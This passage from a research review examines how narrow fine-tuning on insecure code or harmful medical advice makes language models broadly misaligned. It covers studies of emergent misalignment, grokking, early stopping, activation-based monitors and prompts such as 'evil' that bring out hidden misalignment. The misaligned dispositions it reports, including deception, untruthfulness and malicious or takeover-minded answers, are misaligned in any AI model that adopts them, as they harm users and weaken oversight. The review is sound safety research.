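Mixing old data into new training, known as replay, works because the loss then measures some of the abilities that the new data leaves out. In the two-weight example, an equal mix of old and new data gives an average gradient of (0.5, 1). A training step then lowers the old loss by 0.05 instead of raising it by 0.1, but it lowers the new loss by only 0.2 instead of 0.5.

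Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can also improve performance on the new task. They pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. With the right amount of replay, the models reached a held-out loss on the new task that would otherwise have required up to 1.87 times as much task data. Replay also reduced forgetting, measured by the loss on web text. In a more realistic test, adding general instructions to the training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its web-navigation accuracy by up to 4.5%, from 32.9% without replay. Replay may help by keeping a model from fitting the noise in a small dataset. It also requires more training steps, since a mix that is half replay takes twice as many to cover the same task data.

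While tuning their runs without replay, Kotha and Liang found that they could repeat the task data 64 times before validation loss began to rise. This does not necessarily contradict *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, where validation loss began to rise after about two epochs, because Kotha and Liang used batches of about 4.2 million tokens (1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens), and the whole task dataset fits into roughly one batch. Their 64 repetitions therefore took only about 64 updates, whereas 64 epochs on 5,000 examples at a batch size of 32 would take about 10,000.

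The figure also comes from models too small to score better than chance on ordinary benchmarks, so Kotha and Liang relied on loss. They measured it on new text from the trained domain, which doesn't show how many repetitions a model can take before its other abilities suffer.

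## Why narrow training can teach a broad behaviour

Damage to shared weights can explain why a model fine-tuned on mathematics gets worse at following instructions. It explains less well why a model fine-tuned on insecure code talks fluently about taking over the world, which looks more like a learned behaviour than a lost ability. A narrow dataset may not fully determine what a model should learn from it.

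Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on several thousand medical questions with harmful answers. The model could memorise each answer. It could learn a narrow rule to give bad advice when the question is medical. Or it could acquire a general disposition to be harmful, which would produce bad medical advice as well as harmful behaviour on other subjects. All three fit the training data, so the training loss doesn't show which one the model has learned. New medical questions would reveal whether it had only memorised the answers, but only questions on other subjects can distinguish the narrow rule from the general disposition. The model's behaviour outside medicine depends on which solution it learns first and which one it ends up with, and the number of epochs could affect both.

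### A model that is harmful in one subject only

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) trained models to learn either the task rule or the general disposition, and compared the two. They had GPT-4o write harmless questions on a topic such as medicine, each with a correct answer and a subtly incorrect one. They then fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on the incorrect answers. Every model became misaligned on unrelated questions but still wrote coherent text.

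Getting a model to misbehave only in medicine was harder. In a talk on the study, Soligo and colleagues reported that mixing in good advice on other subjects did not work. They succeeded by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour elsewhere:

`total loss = loss on the bad advice + β × divergence from the original model on other subjects`

The KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A model can learn the narrow solution, but ordinary fine-tuning produces the general one.

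Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution was more efficient than the narrow one, meaning that it lowered the training loss more for a weight change of the same size. It was also more stable, meaning that the training loss rose less after a small disturbance to the solution. For weight changes of the same size, the general solution also had a larger effect on the model's predictions on pretraining text.

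The first two measures, efficiency and stability, suggest why training favours the general solution. Gradient descent follows the steepest way down, so it is likely to reach the more efficient solution first, because that solution achieves more with a smaller change. Each batch contains only a few examples, which makes the updates noisy, so training is more likely to stay at a stable solution, which tolerates small errors. But Soligo and colleagues chose these measures to explain a result they already knew. They list this as a limitation, noting that the measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they did not test whether the measures predict how a model will generalise.

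### What this predicts for longer training

The following predictions about epochs are inferences from Soligo and colleagues' account, not results. Longer training should strengthen or preserve the broad behaviour rather than gradually narrow it. Most of the change should come while the training loss is still falling, because a loss near zero leaves little gradient to move the weights. A model held at the narrow solution by a penalty should drift towards the general one if training continues without the penalty.

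*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for the first two predictions. In most of the combinations of model and dataset it tested, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as training loss fell. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that had learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no convincing case. Some pairs of runs seemed to fit, but the gap in alignment between them shrank as the researchers sampled more answers, which suggests that it was mostly noise. The search covered only one model and one dataset, so it can't rule out a narrow solution that other settings would reach.

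### Whether the disposition exists before fine-tuning

A model could easily learn a general disposition if it already contained most of it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) contrasts this "inference" account with an "accumulation" account. On the inference account, bad examples shift the model's internal representation of the kind of author who would write them, and the model uses that representation on every subject. On the accumulation account, the broad change is a side effect of updating weights that many tasks share.

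Nadaf ran the same responses through an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations between the two runs had much in common across four unrelated subjects, including code. Removing the shared component throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared component to the original model without any fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

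However, removing the component also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. When the model could not learn the general disposition, it did not learn the task rule instead. This may be because the task rule is the same disposition with a restriction added ("be harmful, but only about medicine"), so it needs the same component.

Nadaf also found that the first update on insecure code favoured misaligned answers to unrelated questions slightly more than the first update on the same code presented as educational. The difference was only about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared, and an update on ordinary chat data favoured misaligned answers more than either. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time and those trained on educational code 4.5–8.0%, so the early difference didn't show up in their answers. The experiments that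 removed and added the component are much better evidence that the disposition was already there. All of these experiments used one 14-billion-parameter model that had already gone through alignment training.

### Grokking and the cost of memorising

Researchers had already studied when very small networks move from memorising examples to learning a general rule. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round at 97. It fitted those equations almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, but showed almost no ability on the other half until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to master it. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation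 grokking.

The full table has 9,312 equations, so at the study's usual batch size of 512, one epoch on half of them takes about nine steps. The network memorised its training data within roughly 110 epochs but took around 100,000 to generalise. The delay was longest when the dataset was barely large enough for the network to generalise at all. With more data, accuracy on the training and held-out equations rose at nearly the same time.

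Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trace the delay in generalising to the size of the weights each solution needs. Their account relies on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. After a network fits its data, it can keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident, but this usually takes larger weights, which weight decay counteracts. Training therefore comes to favour the solution that gives the most confidence for a given size of weights. A memorised lookup needs more weight for every example it stores, while a general rule covers new examples without needing more. If the lookup is quicker to learn, the network memorises first and moves to the rule later.

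To test this, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while networks that had learned the rule did not. The theory also predicted that a network that had learned the rule would lose it if training continued on a small enough part of the data, an effect nobody had reported. When that part was below a critical size, accuracy on unseen sums fell from perfect to nearly zero, whatever the strength of weight decay. Because the effect was predicted in advance, it is much stronger evidence for the theory than an explanation of a known effect would be.

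### A worked example

The same reasoning can cover all three solutions to the bad medical advice. The costs here are invented and stand for the size of the weight change each solution needs:

- The lookup costs 2 units per example.
- The general disposition costs 300 units, however many examples there are.
- The task rule costs 500 units: 300 for the harmful behaviour and 200 for restricting it to medicine.

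The lookup takes 2N units for N different examples. The disposition takes 300 units, so it needs fewer than the lookup above 150 examples. The task rule needs fewer units than the lookup above 250 examples, but never fewer than the disposition. A penalty on changes outside medicine, like the one Soligo and colleagues used, would add units to the disposition. The last column assumes it adds 400.

| Different examples | Lookup | Task rule | Disposition | Cheapest | Cheapest with the penalty |
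|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 500 | 300 | Lookup | Lookup |
| 200 | 400 | 500 | 300 | Disposition | Lookup |
| 400 | 800 | 500 | 300 | Disposition | Task rule |

Repeating the data doesn't change how much the model has to store for each solution, because 100 examples seen ten times are still only 100 answers. On this account, extra epochs give training more time to reach the solution that requires the least storage, and the number of different examples determines which solution that is. Many epochs should then favour memorisation on a very small dataset and the disposition on a large one. This is also a prediction, and nobody knows how much a language model actually has to store for either solution.

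The example also suggests that harmful data from several subjects should make a model more likely to learn the disposition, since a set of task rules would need a restriction for each subject. Consistent with this, Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects produced more broad misalignment than the greater variety of data and the simple combination of each subject's weight changes could explain.

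### Where the comparison with grokking breaks down

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far too little weight decay to cause a change of solution in this way. AdamW, the optimiser in most of these studies, shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. At Power and colleagues' usual settings, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, this alone would shrink the weights by 63% over 1,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.01, which are fairly typical for a LoRA run, it would shrink them by 0.1%.

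Experiments on small networks confirm that weight decay affects grokking. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found in 356 runs that weight decay had to reach about 1 before networks grokked almost every time. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), none of six networks grokked when the researchers froze either the weight decay or the overall size of the weights, while all three unmodified networks did. Yet the network in Power and colleagues' best-known run grokked without weight decay. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation, and suggest that gradient descent may itself push weights to be small, though less strongly than weight decay does.

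Training length differs just as much. Kopiczko and colleagues' longest runs lasted 256 epochs, which is extreme for fine-tuning but still hundreds of times shorter than the division run's 100,000 epochs. Grokking is also rare outside artificial tasks. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), researchers have produced it with other kinds of data mainly by starting from unnaturally large weights. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that grokking occurs in a simple linear model and that training settings can lengthen the delay or remove it.

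The most important difference between grokking and fine-tuning is that grokking networks start from random weights and have to build the general rule, which takes time. When Varma and colleagues simulated a rule that was as quick to learn as the lookup, performance on new data improved from the start and there was no grokking. If a language model already contains a harmful disposition, as Nadaf's results suggest, Varma and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect a long delay between memorising the data and becoming broadly misaligned. The delay therefore probably doesn't carry over to fine-tuning, though the theory's comparison of efficiency may.

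Even small networks that learn a general rule don't always keep it. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that grokked and then lost the ability to generalise after much longer training. Weight decay reduced this decline in one of the two types of network studied.

### Evidence against a single general solution

Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets learned nearly the same direction in their activations. Such a direction is the average difference between a model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The cosine similarity between the directions was above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Removing one model's direction also made models trained on other data behave better. Both results are what one would expect if there were a single general solution.

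In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a wider range of data. They included datasets of unusual aesthetic preferences, which can also cause emergent misalignment, and rewrote some datasets as code without changing their content.

| Model | Training datasets compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
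| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The directions from two datasets were similar when both datasets looked like ordinary conversation, and mostly differed when one of them was code. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction cut this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This result comes from a single pair of datasets, but it should not have happened if both models had learned the same direction.

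Li and colleagues also found that misalignment was strongest on questions similar to the training data. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 prompts was from the training examples. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, this distance had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers. A disposition that applied equally to every subject would not show this pattern. For comparison, the average correlation was −0.08 in four models that had only been instructed to act evil, but their individual values ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so the contrast is less clear than the averages suggest. The behaviour seems to be broad but stronger on questions closer to the training data, which is still compatible with a general solution that some questions trigger more easily than others.

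Models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in different ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets for one epoch each and measured eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They scored the change in each behaviour on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result. They compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual eight-question test of emergent misalignment. In a typical pair, the behaviour that differed most had scores 0.28 apart, about four times what chance variation in the test questions would produce. The usual test still tracked the overall amount of change well, so these models may share a general tendency that takes different forms.

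Some apparent changes in a model's disposition may partly reflect surface features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found at first that a few good examples removed misalignment almost immediately, and apparently permanently. Much of this effect depended on the lengths of the training responses. When the lengths were equalised, models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

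### Dependence on the starting checkpoint

If a model's existing representations determine which solution is easiest to learn, the same fine-tuning should have different effects on different starting models. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, the average change was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The second figure may be due more to the method than to the model, because LoRA left part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture unchanged.

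In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took OLMo3 checkpoints from a single pretraining run, so that architecture did not vary, and fine-tuned them on insecure code. They then measured how much probability the models gave to misaligned answers on unrelated questions. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect changed direction repeatedly over the course of pretraining.

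The checkpoints also varied in ways that ordinary benchmarks did not show. One test gave the model sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, then a sum whose answer broke the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 81% of these after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, none after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow solutions compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent pretraining data may determine which one dominates. For fine-tuning, they only conjecture that the representations linking insecure code to other bad behaviour may break and recover during pretraining.

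These checkpoints came from before alignment training, so the changes of direction may not carry over to finished chat models. Other differences between checkpoints persisted after further training. Wen and colleagues used their tests to pick a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that generalised well and one at 4.9 trillion that generalised badly. They then trained both on mathematics, following Ren and colleagues' multi-epoch approach. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA and the later one 29.8%, despite its extra pretraining. The same number of epochs can therefore lead to different amounts of generalisation beyond the training task, depending on the starting checkpoint.

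## Broad misalignment that appears late in a single epoch

A model may learn its fine-tuning task before it picks up a harmful disposition from the same training. A developer could then stop training in between and keep a model that does the task but behaves normally elsewhere. Schreiber and Goldstein found this gap in most of the runs where fine-tuning on insecure code produced broad misalignment, and they argue that these models were overtrained. When they used bad medical advice instead, the misalignment appeared almost immediately.

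### Thirteen models and two kinds of code

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families, with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model for one epoch on insecure code and separately on secure code, then repeated both runs with a second random seed. One result is missing, leaving 23 comparisons. The alignment gap is the secure-code model's average score minus the insecure-code model's, on the 0-to-10 scale of the 240-sentence test. A model counts as misaligned if the gap is statistically significant.

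The researchers wrote a new test because the original study of emergent misalignment had relied on eight questions picked for their interesting answers. In that study, the misalignment rate was 20% on those eight questions but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

GPT-4o also became misaligned on the new test after training on insecure code, scoring 77.0%, compared with 90.4% after training on secure code and 91.8% before any fine-tuning. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the insecure-code model scored 63.5%, the secure-code model 83.0% and the original GPT-4o 75.5%. More than a third of the gap between the two fine-tuned models therefore came from the secure-code model improving on the original. The insecure-code model still refused 98.1% of openly harmful requests.

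Only two of the 12 open models were misaligned on both seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1 had gaps of 3.06 and 4.42 points, and Qwen3-235B had gaps of 1.02 and 1.21. Three more models were misaligned on one seed, making seven affected runs. Six of the seven remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In one Llama run, the insecure-code model scored significantly better than its secure counterpart. This is probably chance, since 23 comparisons should produce about one false positive at the usual threshold.

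### When the misalignment appeared

In the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the alignment gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply. By step 8 the model had already learned 93.3% of the task, by this measure:

`task progress = (initial security − current security) ÷ (initial security − final security) × 100`

Security here is the model's score for writing secure code on held-out problems, which falls as the model learns to write insecure code. Progress is the share of the total fall that has happened by a given checkpoint. If the score starts at 90, ends at 10 and is 20 at some checkpoint, progress at that checkpoint is 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%. The finished model is at 100% by definition, so progress measures how close a checkpoint is to the finished model, not how often the code is insecure.

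At a batch size of 128, eight steps cover 1,024 examples, or about a fifth of the data. DeepSeek-V3.1 therefore learned most of the task from that fifth, and the broad misalignment appeared during the rest of the epoch.

For each affected run, Schreiber and Goldstein worked backwards from the last checkpoint until they found one without a significant alignment gap, which they call safe. The table also shows how many examples the model had seen by that checkpoint.

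| Model | Seed | Final alignment gap | Last safe step | Examples seen | Task progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 3.06 | 8 | 1,024 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 4.42 | 8 | 1,024 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 2.29 | 36 | 4,608 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 1.02 | 24 | 3,072 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 1.21 | 12 | 1,536 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 1.00 | 32 | 4,096 | 100.0% |
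| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 2.06 | 28 | 3,584 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven runs, stopping at the last safe checkpoint would have kept at least 90% of the task, and the average was 93%. Schreiber and Goldstein say safe checkpoints typically fall between steps 8 and 24, but three of the seven came later. A developer couldn't reuse one model's stopping point for another, since even the two Qwen3-235B runs, which differed only in their random seed, had safe checkpoints 12 steps apart.

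Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, had looked for the same interval and were much less hopeful. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on secure and insecure code with five seeds and tested it every ten steps. One test measured how much probability the model gave to harmful words, such as "hitman" instead of "therapist" in a reply to someone who has had enough of their husband. The secure-code and insecure-code models began to differ on tests like this after about 40 steps. Their performance on the coding task had diverged earlier but kept improving, so stopping at 40 steps would have meant weaker performance on it.

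In both studies, the coding behaviour changes first. Their results differ on whether it has finished changing when the misalignment starts, which may depend on the model. The studies also use different measures. Schreiber and Goldstein scored only text that the models wrote. Probabilities can begin to shift before the change appears in sampled text, so the broad misalignment may have started somewhat earlier than their safe checkpoints suggest.

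### When untruthfulness comes with the task

Schreiber and Goldstein also compared TruthfulQA scores at every checkpoint. Insecure-code training made the model significantly less truthful in 13 runs, nearly twice as many as showed an alignment gap. In 11 of the 13, the model had already learned most of the task by the last safe checkpoint, 99% of it on average. They call this pattern "solve-then-generalize" because the model masters the narrow task before further updates affect related behaviour.

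In the other two runs, the model became untruthful before it had learned much of the task. The last safe checkpoint was step 3 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (seed 200), with 5.9% of the task learned, and step 12 for Llama-3.1-70B (seed 100), with none learned. Stopping early therefore did not help in either case. In the DeepSeek run, code security and truthfulness fell together, with a correlation of 0.89. Schreiber and Goldstein call this pattern "generalize-first" and suggest that the model learned something like "be deceptive", with insecure code as one instance of it. One would expect this if the general solution is the more efficient one, as Soligo and colleagues found for bad advice.

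The pattern seems to vary between runs of the same model. With the other seed, the same two models had safe checkpoints at 100% and 93.2% of the task. A developer who found a safe interval in one run would have to look for it again in the next.

A checkpoint can also pass one test and fail the other. The DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run in the table was safe by alignment score until step 36, but it had become less truthful than its secure-code counterpart long before then. If a checkpoint has to pass both tests, four of the seven runs keep at least 90% of the task, down from five.

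Schreiber and Goldstein propose that behaviours closest to the training task degrade first. This predicts that truthfulness should degrade before general alignment, because handing someone flawed code without a warning is a kind of deception. More runs became untruthful than developed an alignment gap, which fits the prediction, but the order within runs mostly doesn't. Of the five runs with both problems, the alignment gap appeared first in three and untruthfulness in one, while in the fifth the last safe step was the same for both. The two tests may differ in how small a change they can detect, so the order is only a rough guide.

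### Reckless medical advice

Training on bad medical advice left almost no interval before misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on this data, and all of them, including the 4-billion-parameter one, became misaligned on the 240-sentence test. Eleven had their last safe checkpoint between steps 1 and 4, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe checkpoint. At those checkpoints, the models had made an average of 38.6% of their eventual progress on the task, with a maximum of 72.4%. Stopping early therefore could not have kept any model aligned while preserving 90% of its progress on the task.

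The figures of 38.6% and 93% aren't directly comparable, though. Progress in the medical runs is measured as the share of the eventual fall in training loss, while progress in the code runs is the score on held-out problems, and loss can keep falling after a task score has levelled off. The step numbers are comparable, and they also show that the misalignment came within the first tenth of the epoch in the medical runs and mostly much later in the code runs.

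The test's subject matter probably explains part of the difference. Some questions are about harm and human safety, which are close to what reckless medical advice teaches directly. A low score may therefore partly reflect that the model has learned the task, and no choice of stopping point can avoid that part while still teaching the task.

Truthfulness was easier to preserve. Seven of the 12 models became less truthful, and four of those seven (57%) had a safe checkpoint after at least 90% of the fall in loss. Schreiber and Goldstein report four of six (67%) because they leave out DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which had no safe checkpoint. They give the example of a model that writes convincing bad advice to test medical students but has to stay truthful when it grades their answers. Such a checkpoint might work for that purpose if the model doesn't also need to be safe on questions about harm.

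### A lower learning rate for GPT-4o

OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave Schreiber and Goldstein only the finished model, so they couldn't choose a checkpoint of GPT-4o. They tried instead to fine-tune on small portions of the dataset in turn. Small portions had no measurable effect, and large ones took the model past the point they were looking for.

They then trained on the full dataset at 0.03 times the default learning rate. The alignment gap fell 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. However, the baseline is uncertain. The reported GPT-4o test scores of 77.0% and 90.4% imply a gap of only 1.34 points, which would make the reduction 58%. They tried only one reduced rate, so a better one may exist.

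This result is more informative about the cause than the checkpoints are. The model was still trained on every example once, but each update changed its weights much less. Training on all the insecure code was therefore not enough to produce the usual amount of misalignment.

### How safe the safe checkpoints are

A statistically insignificant result can mean that there is no difference or that the measurement was too noisy to detect one. Among the finished models, Qwen3-235B counts as misaligned with a gap of 1.02 points. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a larger gap of 1.34 points on the seed where it counts as unaffected, but its scores varied so much that the p-value was 0.205, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 3.4 points. The true gap could therefore have been zero or as large as DeepSeek-V3.1's. Llama-3.1-70B counts as unaffected on one seed with a gap of 0.99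 points and a p-value of 0.051.

The same rule determines which checkpoints count as safe. A stricter study would set the largest acceptable gap in advance, say 0.3 points, and call a checkpoint safe only if the whole confidence interval lay below it. Some checkpoints in the table might meet this standard, particularly those of DeepSeek-V3.1, where the gap was visibly near zero before it widened. Where the scores were noisy, as for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the step at which misalignment "appears" may just be the step at which it grew large enough to detect.

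Picking the latest checkpoint that passes a test also favours checkpoints that passed by luck. Zhang and colleagues compared 29 learning-rate schedules, and the largest apparent advantage of one run over another was 17 points out of 100 on a set of 24 questions, but about two points on a set of 320. A developer who selects a checkpoint this way should test it again on new questions.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested two early-stopped models harder by adding system prompts meant to bring out bad behaviour, such as an instruction to be evil. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored 3 or less out of 10.

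| Model and added prompt | Secure-code model | Stopped early | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, "evil" | 36% | 45% | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B, "malicious", "evil" or "insecure" | 21–27% | 43–48% | 52–53% |

The early-stopped DeepSeek model behaved more like the secure-code model, so stopping seems to have prevented most of the change. The early-stopped Qwen model was nearly as bad as the fully trained one. It had passed the ordinary test, but much of the misalignment was already there and a suitable prompt could bring it out. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge this in an appendix, and it seriously qualifies their claim that early stopping "eliminates" emergent misalignment. Early stopping mostly hid the problem in one of the only two open models that were consistently misaligned.

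A checkpoint can match a secure-code model and still be misaligned, since 22% of the secure-code DeepSeek model's answers were misaligned even without an added prompt. Such a checkpoint has avoided only the additional harm of insecure code, not the harm of fine-tuning in general. Finding one also requires a corrected copy of the dataset, which researchers can make but a developer whose data contains flaws by accident won't have.

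### More updates, but no repetition

Every run lasted one epoch, so no model saw an example twice, and the study can't show that repetition causes broad misalignment. The models also didn't overfit in the usual sense, because they didn't get worse at writing insecure code for new problems. They overfitted only if alignment is used as the held-out measure. They can fairly be called "overtrained" because they trained for longer than their task required, but the term doesn't mean "trained for too many epochs" here.

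The checkpoints don't isolate the effect of the number of updates either, because each step also added 128 new examples. DeepSeek-V3.1 might have become misaligned after step 8 because its weights continued to change or because it was trained on more examples of insecure code. Training it on only the first 1,024 examples for all 43 steps would help to separate these explanations. If it still became misaligned, further updates without new examples would be enough to cause the misalignment. The GPT-4o result points towards the size and number of the updates as the cause, though it comes from another model.

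It is also unclear how much the models were still learning after the task score levelled off. A checkpoint that scores 100% writes code as insecure as the finished model's, but further training may still increase the model's confidence and lower its training loss. In most of Zhang and colleagues' runs, misalignment rose as training loss fell. Both findings can be true if the coding score reaches its maximum before the loss stops falling. Misalignment would then appear while the model was still learning, but after the part of learning that the developer cares about.

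### Size and model family

Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between the number of parameters and the alignment gap after training on insecure code, and suggest that models need more than about 200 billion parameters to become misaligned reliably. Their data cover 13 models, including GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate. The only open models above 200 billion parameters were from DeepSeek and Qwen, while the largest Llama had 70 billion and the largest GPT-OSS 120 billion, so the data can't separate the effect of size from that of model family. Size is not the only factor, because DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version are equally large but had average gaps of 3.74 and 1.82 points. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the two largest effects could be driving the correlation.

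A general threshold is hard to reconcile with the medical results, where even the smallest model became misaligned. The correlation with size was stronger there (0.90), so larger models may well be more susceptible. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one Llama run on insecure code, 4.0% of answers were misaligned, compared with 29.2% in another run on subtly wrong professional advice. Insecure code seems to be a weak trigger in small models, so a low rate of misalignment after training on it doesn't show that a small model is safe with other data.

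### Hallucination as an early warning

Early stopping would be easier if a harmless sign appeared before the dangerous behaviour. In the workshop study *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) propose hallucination as such a sign. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on 9,986 medical examples and, separately, on 7,444 mathematics examples. Each dataset had normal, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions, giving six runs. They saved a checkpoint every two steps and used GPT-4.1-mini to score the answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination and for malice.

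On the misaligned medical data, hallucination began to rise at step 2 and malice at steps 14 to 16. By step 20, malice scores had reached 31 with the mild data and 47 with the strong data. Park and colleagues conclude that hallucination precedes malice by 18 to 22 checkpoints, which would give a developer time to intervene.

The onsets they report are only 12 to 14 steps apart. At two steps per checkpoint, that gives six to seven checkpoints of warning, far fewer than the 18 to 22 they state. The order of the onsets may still be right, at least for this model and dataset. They did not test whether stopping training between the onsets would have prevented the malice.

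Hallucination would also give false alarms, since on the mathematics data it rose above 60 while malice stayed below 1. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, notes that hallucination increases with any fine-tuning, benign or malicious, and so subtracts the scores of a secure-code model. When the training data consists of wrong medical answers, a rise in false statements may show only that the model is learning what it was given. The order was also different in Schreiber and Goldstein's medical runs, where general alignment usually declined before truthfulness. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, not invented facts, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they give little reason to rely on one fixed order.

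### Signals inside the model

Measurements of a model's internal state may be a better signal of misalignment, but simple ones have not worked. *An Emergent Mirage* tracked gradient size and the direction of the LoRA updates during training, and neither consistently predicted when misalignment would begin. The model's internal representations drifted back and forth whether it was becoming more or less aligned.

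Nghiem and colleagues had more success by measuring how the model's activations moved along directions chosen in advance. Before fine-tuning, they found a direction for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its activations had moved along each direction. A statistical model fitted on other fine-tuning datasets predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements, and the monitor gave a warning when the predicted rate went above 6%.

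On three new datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it gave a warning no later than the checkpoint where the answers themselves crossed the threshold. Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein's method, it needs no secure twin of the dataset. However, fitting the predictor for each model requires earlier runs, some of them harmful, and Nghiem and colleagues warn that a new architecture, a longer run or a switch from LoRA to full fine-tuning may require refitting.

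## What further epochs do to broad misalignment

Schreiber and Goldstein trained every model for only one epoch, so no model saw an example twice. A second or third epoch could strengthen broad misalignment, leave it unchanged, or replace it with narrow bad behaviour as the model memorises the training answers. In most measurements over two or three epochs, misalignment rose or held steady, but hardly any measurements go beyond three epochs.

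### Telling the outcomes apart

After extra epochs on bad medical advice, a model's answers to new medical questions and to unrelated ones show which outcome has occurred.

| After more epochs | New medical questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Broad behaviour strengthens | Bad advice | More misaligned answers |
| Broad behaviour levels off | Bad advice | About as many misaligned answers |
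| Only the task rule remains | Bad advice | Sensible answers |
| Only memorised answers remain | Mostly good advice | Sensible answers |
| The model breaks down | Garbled text | Garbled text |
| The model slips into its training format | Bad advice | Medical advice, whatever the question |

Broad misalignment has gone only if sensible answers replace the misaligned ones. Garbled text and off-topic medical advice can also lower the misalignment rate without making the model better aligned.

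Most studies use a judge model that scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. This rule stops incoherent answers from counting as misaligned, but they can still lower the misalignment rate. Suppose that after one epoch 30 answers in 100 are misaligned and the rest are fine, and that after eight epochs 18 are misaligned, 42 are fine and 40 are incoherent. The rate has fallen from 30% to 18%, but the share of coherent answers that are misaligned is still 30%.

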